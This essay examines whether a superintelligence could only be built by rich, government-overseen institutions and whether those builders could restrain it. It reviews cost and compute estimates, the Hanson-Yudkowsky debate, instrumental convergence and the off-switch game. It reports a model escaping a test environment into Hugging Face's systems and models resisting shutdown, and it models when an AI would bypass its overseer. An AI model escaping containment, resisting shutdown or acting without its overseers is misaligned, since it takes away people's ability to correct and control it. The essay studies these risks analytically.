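# Who Would Build a Superintelligence, and Would They Restrain It?

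## The claim and its four parts

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists as of late 2026, but several large companies are trying to build one, and researchers and politicians disagree about whether anyone could keep it under control. One common reassurance is that, although such a machine might be dangerous, only rich institutions could build it, and those institutions have good reasons to be careful and are watched by governments.

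In the strongest version of the argument, the most capable AI systems come from data centres that cost billions of dollars, so their builders are few, large and easy to find. Governments can inspect these builders, fine them, or cut off their supply of chips. The people who run them would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so they will test what they build, limit what it can do, and keep it switched off if the tests go badly. If a dangerous system escapes anyway, or a reckless group builds one in secret, that system starts with little hardware of its own and faces states and companies that own most of the world's chips and run powerful AI systems themselves.

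That argument makes four separate claims:

1. Cost: only well-funded institutions can build a superintelligence.
2. Oversight: governments will oversee those institutions.
3. Restraint: builders under oversight will want to restrain what they build, and will be able to.
4. Defence: states and companies could stop a system that escaped its builder, or that someone else built.

Cost, oversight and restraint form a chain. If every builder is rich, governments oversee every rich builder, and every builder under oversight restrains its system, then nobody faces an unrestrained superintelligence. A single exception breaks the chain, and defence then has to deal with what people in the field call a rogue system, meaning an AI acting outside the control of whoever is responsible for it, whatever the cause.

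*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives an example that shows that the claims are distinct. A laboratory keeps its superintelligence deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. The builder is as rich and careful as anyone could ask for. But the machine is useless until somebody acts on its output, and once the laboratory asks it for a cancer cure and injects the resulting chemical into millions of people, the machine can affect the outside world. Meanwhile, other teams catch up. Alexander points out that about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, people had chess programs of that strength on their laptops. Even if twenty teams keep their machines in caves, a slightly less responsible twenty-first team might let one out.

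Chess is one narrow game, so its ten-year span is weak evidence of how fast a superintelligence would spread. It does show that a cost barrier can be real on the day of a discovery and gone a decade later, and that having money and supervision doesn't guarantee control.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, made a similar separation in June 2023 and put it into numbers. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks experts to give probabilities for four statements:

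- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

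The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming the two are independent. Suppose somebody answers 50% for A, 20% for B, 50% for C and 90% for D. The bracket is then 60%, and the whole product is 3%. If the same person gives the defences only a 50% chance of working, the risk is 15%. Most of the disagreement between a calm expert and a worried one could come from their answers to D.

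Bengio's formula measures only the danger from the spread of superhuman AI. If no midsize company can ever afford one, P(A) is zero and so is the product, even though a giant company could still have built one and lost control of it. The formula also has no term for government oversight, because respondents have to assume that regulation stays as it is. Both omissions are good reasons to keep cost, oversight and restraint as separate questions.

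### What a builder needs, and what a copier needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a huge collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output.

Training sets those numbers. The developer starts with random weights, feeds in text, makes the program guess what comes next, and adjusts the weights so that the right guess becomes a little more likely. The developer repeats this over trillions of words. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. When the model is run after training, the weights stay fixed and the computer uses them to produce answers.

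Training a model takes far more compute (computing operations and the chips that perform them) than running it to produce an answer. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and running takes two per weight for every token the model reads or writes. For a model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text, training needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Writing a 1,000-token answer needs about 2 × 10¹⁵, so one training run uses as much arithmetic as 60 billion answers. Real figures vary a lot, because many models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and a model working on a hard problem may write far more than 1,000 tokens. But anyone who obtains the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training.

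Weights are easy to carry. At two bytes each, a trillion of them make a two-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Running a model that size at a useful speed takes something like a rack of data-centre chips, which a hobbyist couldn't afford but a medium-sized firm or a well-funded criminal group easily could. If the developer releases the model as an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights without having to steal them.

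Chips are easier to track than files. Factories have to make chips, somebody has to ship them, and they need power and cooling for as long as they run. Bengio's May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* put the power draw of a 10,000-chip training cluster on the order of a million watts, compared with about 12 for a human brain. Such a facility is hard to hide. Officials can also count chips at the factory gate or at the border. When one company buys a chip, there is one fewer for other companies, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

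An inspector who counts chips won't know what they are being used for, though. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan makes this objection in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 essay in Persuasion against a proposed treaty that would ban superintelligence. The treaty's supporters want to look for large data centres by satellite, and Kaplan replies that the same building might be used to stream films or process shopping orders. His objection is fair if inspectors have only satellite pictures, but weaker if they can enter the building and read the logs.

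Training methods are even harder to contain than weights, because they can spread through published papers and engineers who change jobs. Better methods also raise algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute, so each improvement that spreads reduces the number of chips the next developer needs. The cost claim could therefore become outdated. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt, accept it for now. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, they write that cutting-edge AI currently takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips, but that serious AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. Whether a small team with a better idea could beat the largest developers even sooner is a separate dispute.

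Bengio worries that anybody can download software, whereas building a nuclear bomb takes material and equipment that are difficult to get. He argues that once a recipe for a rogue AI is public and the hardware is cheap enough, it takes only one or a few people who want to use it. Knowing how to build a safe AI doesn't stop someone from following the recipe for a rogue one.

### How much oversight is oversight?

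When people say that governments do or don't "oversee" AI, they can mean anything from an informal agreement to a government takeover. Most of these meanings fit into five levels of oversight.

| Level | What the builder must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Obey the general law | Act after harm, as with any company |
| Voluntary pledge | Nothing enforceable | Persuade, or shame a company that breaks its word |
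| Duty to disclose | Report large training runs, test results or accidents | Learn of a danger and punish silence |
| Prior approval | Get permission before training or release | Refuse |
| State ownership | Follow the owner's orders | Decide what to build and whether to run it |

The accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 is a clear example of a voluntary pledge. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text allows that the steps might later become law, which would move the companies up a level or two. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal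 liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk.

An American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to disclose training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a little less than the worked example above. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, proposed something like prior approval. It called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, but no licences or audits for models below a significant capability threshold. OpenAI was therefore asking for regulation of systems it had not yet built while it carried on freely with its existing ones. That may well have been sensible, but it depends heavily on someone noticing when a model crosses the threshold.

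State ownership has so far been mostly talk. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, from June 2026, mentions reported discussions among senior American officials about taking equity stakes in the big AI companies. A minority stake would give the government a share of the profits and perhaps some votes, but would fall far short of control. Bengio would prefer neutral international organisations to develop the most powerful systems, which would be a kind of joint ownership by many states.

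The table does not rank the arrangements by safety. With pledges and disclosure alone, a government may know exactly what is happening and still have no power to prevent it, so safety depends on the builder's own restraint. Prior approval lets officials refuse a dangerous system, provided they can tell it from a safe one. A state that owns the laboratory is itself a builder, with military rivals to worry about and possibly no higher authority to stop it. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares want treaties that also forbid governments from building a superintelligence.

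The United States now works mainly through pledges and voluntary testing. In October, Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

### Who makes the claim and who rejects it

Hardly anyone asserts all four claims together. Kaplan comes closest. In the Persuasion essay, Kaplan wants government experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, expects even a superintelligent AI to sit and wait for instructions, and would use benevolent AI to protect against malevolent AI. Trump relies on government oversight. On 14 September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies (The New Daily, *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed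 is 'high IQ president'*, 2026). The government could have that power without using it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, relies on good engineering to restrain AI. He said in Seoul on 12 October that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than making jets, and that AI improves too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly (Park Ji-eun, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, 2026, in Korean).

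The machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan is calm for a different reason. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". If he is right, there is nothing to restrain and the four claims don't apply to anything. The reassurance examined here has to work even if he is wrong.

Critics dispute different parts of the claim. The historian Michael Bess disputes the part about restraint. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) expects the power these machines confer, and the logic of arms races, to give builders strong incentives to push caution aside. Bengio considers the reply that people won't build something they know to be unsafe, and answers that they can be greedy, malicious or mistaken about what is safe. His example is the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty over whether it might ignite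 the atmosphere. Bengio also doubts the claim about defence, because software copies itself easily and people who depend on a system may resist switching it off.

Kaplan and the critics can draw opposite lessons from the same event. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a supposedly secure test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off the relevant safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks. Kaplan stresses that the model then finished its task and reported the results, with no sign of ambitions of its own. That is decent evidence about the model's motives. But restraint also requires a builder to be able to contain its system, and OpenAI, a rich and expert company, failed to contain a model that was only following instructions.

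Some of the sharpest doubts come from inside the companies. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* (2026) describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees, including senior people at all the major Western laboratories, asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have also called for more regulation. According to JC Post's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026), Vice President JD Vance found it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and suspected "a Trojan horse". Vance may be right that established companies would profit from rules their smaller rivals can't afford. The companies may also be sincere when they say they don't expect to hold back for long while their competitors carry on.

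## Arguments about who would build it first

Whether only a rich institution could build a superintelligence depends a lot on where progress in AI comes from. If most of it comes from a few deep insights, a small group that finds the last one might overtake everyone else. If it comes from many small improvements and large numbers of chips, the organisations with the most of both should get there first.

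Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate they held in 2011. Their core disagreement is simpler than the book's length of more than 700 pages suggests, and they spend a fair number of those pages trying to understand each other's position.

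### A brain in a box in a basement

Yudkowsky expected an AI to become good enough at AI research to improve its own design. Each improved version would then be better at finding further improvements, a process nicknamed "foom". He thought the jump might take weeks or even hours, but his argument would still hold if it took two years.

A small team can win this way only if intelligence depends mainly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and much less on what the mind has already learned. Yudkowsky supported this view by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their brains have almost exactly the same areas, and evolution had only about five million years to change anything, so the difference in design must be small. Yet humans have science, and chimpanzees play no part in the economy. In 2011 he guessed that researchers needed about ten more big insights into intelligence, certainly more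 than one and probably fewer than a hundred.

The gains also have to stay with the team that makes them. The AI programs of 2008 had very different designs and could hardly use each other's parts. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs that learned about apples separately would think in different languages, even if they ran the same code. An AI could therefore rewrite itself far more easily than it could sell the improvement to anyone else.

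The hardware also has to be cheap. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a well-designed mind of human intelligence could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe one from 1996.

Hanson thought minds were more like cities. New York has many design flaws, but few New Yorkers would move to a better-planned city built in the desert, because a city's strength comes mostly from many people doing many specific things. A mind would likewise need a vast stock of knowledge, routines and tricks, and an AI built in a basement would have to get all of that from the rest of the world.

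Hanson's main historical example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, then using those tools to build still better ones. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The project was a very strong candidate for foom, but it did not take off. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

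Hanson also looked at the three occasions when growth sped up dramatically. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, because other species could hardly copy them. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking land and neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from being an early home of the industrial revolution, but it didn't take over the world. Information had come to leak more easily over time, and Hanson expected AI to leak too, as the early variety of designs settled into common standards.

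Hanson didn't deny that something special had happened to humans, but he thought that most human power since then came from accumulated culture. A group of people with improved brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to modern society. A basement AI would have to make a series of design breakthroughs, each as important as language, all in the same basement. He said the chance of this was small, but that somebody ought to be working on it.

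They also disagreed about whether anyone would have time to react. Hanson pointed out that if foom took two years and outsiders noticed after one, the world would have a year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

Only Hanson's side of the debate supports the reassurance, and it does so only partly. If AI grows out of the whole economy because knowledge spreads easily, then no small team in a basement would build a superintelligence first. But because knowledge spreads easily, many others could build one soon afterwards.

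### How large the winner would be

In chapter 5 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether a single project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises the chapter for an online reading group. In past technology races, the leader has typically been a few months to a few years ahead. If AI rises from human level to superintelligence within weeks, a lead of a few months is enough, because the runner-up will still be near human level when the leader reaches superintelligence. If the rise takes decades, several projects will probably advance together.

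Bostrom leaves open how large the winning project would be. A small team could win if open research has already supplied most of the insights and somebody only has to put them together. He also separates the people who work on a project from the people who control it, since thousands of engineers may answer to a few bosses. Grace, by contrast, describes how an AI could do most of the world's work without any single group being in charge of it. A company might sell copies of its AI to customers all over the world, each of whom adapts it to their own goals.

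Bostrom thinks that a government which saw an intelligence explosion coming might well want to take over a promising project. Its ability to oversee projects depends partly on their size, because a very large project is easy to watch, while a small one designed from the start to be secret is hard to trace. Officials may also fail to see the danger, especially if companies and academics fight any suggestion that their research is dangerous.

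One member of the reading group concluded from this that a government that fears small teams has a reason to race them with a team of its own. A government can nationalise the most successful project fairly easily, because that project hires famous experts and sends them to conferences, but banning every small project is much harder. International cooperation has a similar weakness, since a country that wants to cheat on a shared AI project might only need to steal some thumb drives, rather than build reactors as it would to cheat on a shared nuclear project.

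### The billion-dollar sum

In a guest reply for the same reading group, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with a better technology will usually still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, because the rest of the world is so much bigger. He also argued that the group will usually do better by selling the technology than by hiding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need its productivity to rise about 10,000-fold to outcompete everyone else.

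A billion dollars a year times 10,000 is $10 trillion a year. World output in 2014 was nearly $80 trillion, so the team would produce about an eighth of it, which Christiano himself called a modest fraction. With a 1,000-fold gain, the team would be economically smaller than the world's armed forces. It would need a gain of nearly 80,000-fold to match the whole world economy.

AI budgets have grown enormously since then, so the calculation needs updating. The table shows the results for some illustrative budgets, taking world output today as about $120 trillion.

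| Yearly budget | Gain needed to reach an eighth of world output | Gain needed to match world output |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (in 2014) | 10,000-fold | 80,000-fold |
| $100,000 (today) | 150,000,000-fold | 1,200,000,000-fold |
| $10 billion (today) | 1,500-fold | 12,000-fold |
| $100 billion (today) | 150-fold | 1,200-fold |

A company with $100 billion to spend is much closer to the threshold than Christiano's billion-dollar team was, while a lone developer is very far from it. The table also makes everyone look closer than they are, because it leaves out any progress the rest of the world makes in the meantime.

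A member of the group objected that nobody needs to outproduce the whole world, since it might be enough to beat the major armies or to steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that a suddenly dominant company is more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with robbing the world. But he accepted that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them if a resource that had seemed unimportant, such as AI research capacity, suddenly became what everybody needed. Speed and surprise therefore matter more than the starting budget, because if the change came slowly, other people would see it and buy in.

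The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slow rise doesn't rule out a single winner. Christiano had compared the arrival of advanced AI to an industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replied that the strongest country has several times been powerful enough to defeat the entire world of 30 years earlier. He gave the example of Germany in 1939, which might have defeated the world of 1910, though one critic objected that its tanks would have run out of fuel. If everything speeds up by a factor of 10 to 100, a 30-year lead shrinks to between four months and three years, and technology projects quite often have leads that long. The leader could also extend its lead by using everyone else's published discoveries while hiding its own.

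Christiano answered that a company that hoards its technology falls behind because it forgoes income that competitors can spend on more research. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had run at a loss for years, but he came to accept that this gets harder in a booming economy, where a rich investor may be relatively poor a year later. They were closest to agreement about states. A government can tax the boom and spend the money on a secret project, and Christiano thought a major power might well pull far enough ahead to win a war. Kokotajlo later said that his original argument contained a big mistake, so the exact figures don't deserve much trust. But by either man's reasoning, a small private team is unlikely to win a slow race.

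### What language models settled

Hanson and Yudkowsky both made predictions that people can now check. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, published about 15 years after the first posts, reviews them and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better.

Yudkowsky won on some points. Hanson had thought highly of Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand, and modern AI systems don't use it. Hanson also thought that computer copies of scanned human brains were slightly more likely to arrive before AI than after it.

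Hanson did better on the questions that affect who builds superintelligence first. AI designs largely converged on one, the transformer. A better transformer helps with speech, pictures and text, so an improvement in one place is useful nearly everywhere. Developers can even average the weights of two closely related models and get a sensible mixture, which counts against the claim that AIs would be unable to understand each other's concepts.

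Yudkowsky was most wrong about compute. In 2012 an image-recognition program called AlexNet set off the current boom in AI, mainly because its makers ran fairly old methods on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network. From 2012 to 2020 the compute used in training runs doubled about every six months. Someone who expected a genius to build a superintelligence on a 1996 desktop would have been very surprised. Language models came from large, expensive projects, as the cost claim predicts.

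Yudkowsky reads the same history differently. In a group chat from September 2021, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) He was surprised that such simple designs could learn general skills and that they improved so fast with more compute. He has a point, since the method for building a language model is short and much closer to the few insights he expected than to Cyc's millions of hand-typed facts. But he was wrong about how much the method would cost to use. The expense keeps out builders with little money, though such a short method is easy to pass on once the cost falls.

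### Could a gaming card be enough?

The success of language models settles the argument only if superintelligence will be a language model. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that it won't be. Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safe, expects a different and far more efficient method to replace today's, and thinks a small group will probably develop it.

Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks that all of it runs more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to be fairly simple, because the instructions for it fit in the human genome. That design, with no upgrades, was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. So a powerful and compact learning method exists, and nobody has yet worked it out.

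Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI will need about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card, for training as well as for running. He also expresses the training estimate as a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²².

That would take about three weeks on ten data-centre chips doing 10¹⁵ operations a second each, or more than six years on a single gaming card doing 10¹⁴. Byrnes allows for many months on a single card, so for one card to be enough, the method would have to use even less computation than his thousandth. He expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips. That is still very little hardware, and he thinks tens of thousands of groups and people around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

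He also expects very little warning. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of work and at most two calendar years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which the same step takes millions of person-years. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned from scratch instead of copying humans. Reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more.

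If Byrnes is right, the cost claim is wrong and so is much of the oversight claim, because inspectors who look for giant data centres would miss the dangerous work. Researchers would be doing it with toy models and publishing it openly. He thinks the new method is probably 5 to 25 years away. He guessed his hardware figure from what he believes the brain computes, and he says nobody yet knows how the cortex works.

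An obvious reply is that with so much money at stake, someone would have found this method already. Byrnes admits that such breakthroughs are rare, but notes that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a math problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a long search doesn't prove the answer is complicated, because many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them. Another reply is that AI agents will discover the new method, in which case the companies with the most agents will probably have it first. Byrnes expects language models to remain research aids like search engines, and says he isn't sure he would care if they did find the method. But a discovery by AI agents would matter for the cost claim, since the first builder would then be rich even if the second weren't.

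Several commenters on the essay doubted that the change would be so sudden. One argued that somebody would first run an inefficient version of the method on a huge cluster. In that case, a large data centre would produce a system able to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. This argument is hard to rebut on the narrow question of who comes first, because a company with 10,000 times the hardware can use a method that is 10,000 times less efficient.

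The same commenter noted that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet getting from that core to today's systems took years of research. Another pointed out that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain may combine something like 20 separate innovations, and researchers who found a few of them might still need years to find the rest. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but if you take a finished one apart and copy it piece by piece, the copy may not run until you add the last piece. Byrnes answered that an AI with half the pieces wouldn't impress anybody who already had language models, so the world would only start paying attention when the work was nearly done.

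The AlphaZero example can support either side. The commenter who expected a clumsy first version estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one. If the same ratio held for Byrnes's method, 2 × 10²² operations would become as many as 6 × 10²⁴, too many for someone to run at home.

The comments also include an argument that training could be cheap. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that much computation costs about $200,000, which should fall to about $30,000 in five years. Many groups can therefore now afford experiments on the scale of a human life, whereas a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations uses 400 lifetimes' worth. These prices cover only the computation, and building a superintelligence would also require knowing how to use it. Another commenter asked why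 the estimate should count one lifetime but ignore the far larger amount of trial and error that evolution spent on designing the brain. The person who gave the figure put some weight on both, and estimated about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if progress with language models stalls.

### The careless builder who comes later

A gaming card may never be enough to build a superintelligence, and the first one may come from a rich, careful and well-supervised company. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky argued that such a company building the first one wouldn't save anyone by itself, because somebody else would build another "3 months or 2 years later".

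He imagined DeepMind getting there first and holding back. Another group would follow within a year, and if that group was Anthropic, it might hold back too. Two years after that, the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from other intelligence agencies. Restraint by three builders doesn't help if the fourth uses the technology without limits. The more builders there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. If each of ten builders independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is 35%.

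One participant in the chat objected that nobody wants an AI that will kill them. Yudkowsky replied that many developers would build one anyway, because they think it would be "super neat" or profitable and don't expect it to do any harm. The participant also suggested that the first builder's safe AI could help to stop the others. Yudkowsky agreed that a sufficiently powerful one could. But an AI that can stop every other project has to be extremely capable and act in dangerous areas, and he didn't believe that anyone could make such a system trustworthy before the next builder arrived. A system weak enough for humans to check everything it does would be much safer but couldn't stop the other projects, so restraining an AI can make it less able to protect everyone else.

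Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The leading group might use its lead for careful testing, but he thinks this would realistically gain months at best.

Yudkowsky's dates are guesses, and he assumed that governments wouldn't risk a nuclear war to stop the later builders. The number of builders also depends heavily on price. There could be thousands if a superintelligence needs only ten chips, but if it keeps needing a giant data centre, there may be only a handful, and a few governments could conceivably police them all. Prompted by a colleague, Yudkowsky added that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, and that it is still better for the world to end a year later than at once.

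Yudkowsky advised companies to start keeping secrets early. If they wait until a system will obviously scale up to AGI, he argued, nearly all the ingredients will already be public, and the next group will need only about three more months. Even a company that publishes nothing may leak the idea. If 150 employees know it, he expected some of them to end up chatting about it with outsiders over a beer.

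## Arguments about whether its builders could restrain it

The company that builds the first superintelligence must be both willing and able to restrain it, and it could be one without the other. OpenAI, for example, wanted to keep its model inside a test environment in July 2026 but failed. A company with perfect control, on the other hand, could still order its system to do something terrible.

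Some builders may not want restraint. Bengio thinks that someone might follow a public recipe for a rogue AI out of hatred or during a psychotic episode. He also expects trouble from people who mean no harm. An army that wants AI agents for a cyberwar, or a company under competitive pressure, may find that its systems work better with more autonomy, and may gradually relax its control over them.

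Whether a builder who does want restraint can achieve it is a more technical dispute, and much of it is about the off switch.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off. It can't play chess while it is off, so it would give a very low value to any action that leads to shutdown. To resist, it needs only a goal, the ability to predict what will happen to it, and the freedom to act on the prediction, not a fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to his friends, while some adults at his lectures had stood up and screamed.

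Bostrom (2012) generalized the argument in *The superintelligent will*. He claimed that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. This is known as instrumental convergence. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a builder can't assume that an intelligent machine will be kind.

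The argument assumes that the system chooses its actions by working out which best serve a goal. Omohundro defended this assumption with a theorem from economics, which shows that others can exploit an agent whose choices don't fit any consistent measure of value. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every ticket. Omohundro expected that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws, so systems with very different designs would all become consistent goal-seekers.

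It also assumes that the system can consider interfering with the switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves the program searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which have no move for dealing with the operator, but much less true of an AI agent that can run commands on a computer, because the software that would shut it down is part of the world it acts on.

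A system may also have other goals that count against resisting. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that an agent doesn't pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument that systems would cause a catastrophe holds only if they care so little about anything else that they would accept the permanent loss of human control to achieve their goal.

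Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will want, and treats its desires as a random draw from all possible ones. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. An AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and make itself smarter, though it does have a reason to stay switched on until it delivers the milk. Stuart Russell's version of Omohundro's argument is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Gallow does find biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping present desires, and having more choices later. The last overlaps with survival in some decisions, since a machine that is off has no later choices, but Gallow insists that the two are different.

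In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney also finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but doubts that it predicts much unless the agent's goals are known. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence is the agent most likely to have such a chance, so his doubts are less reassuring about a superintelligence than about other agents.

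Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test in which real models had sometimes resisted shutdown. The researchers read the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they told it plainly that complying with shutdown came first, the resistance vanished. It is reassuring that one clear sentence was enough for that model. But the behavior they saw roughly matches what Omohundro described. He claimed that the robot would avoid shutdown in order to get its job done, not that it would have a survival instinct.

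### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone. Their game has a robot and a human. The robot aims to do whatever is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, who then gets whatever the action is worth.
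- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the human judges perfectly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. So the robot waits and leaves the switch alone, which gains it 6 on average, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

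Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time and the robot is 99% sure the action is good. Acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 20, or about 8.9. The robot no longer waits, because it expects the human to block a good action far more often than to stop a bad one.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
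|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 1 | 7 | Wait |
| 70% | 10% | 1 | 5.7 | Wait |
| 70% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | Act |
| 99% | 0% | 9.7 | 9.9 | Wait |
| 99% | 10% | 9.7 | 8.9 | Act |

With these payoffs and a 10% error rate, the robot stops waiting once it is about 95% confident. A robot that is 99% confident would still wait for a human who errs less than about 2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human never errs, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the human's decision has to carry information. The robot would learn nothing from a switch that went off at random, so it would have no reason to leave it working. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the mathematics to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends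 on only five statistics.

Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But a superintelligence's builders might be in roughly the toddler's position. They may know what they want better than it does, but they can't follow its plans, and if they can only guess whether a plan is good, their error rate is 50%. The table shows that even a robot that is 70% confident would then act without them.

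Making the robot less confident helps only up to a point. A robot that is very unsure of what people want will leave its off switch alone, but it also won't know what to propose, so a builder who restrains it this way gives up some performance. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

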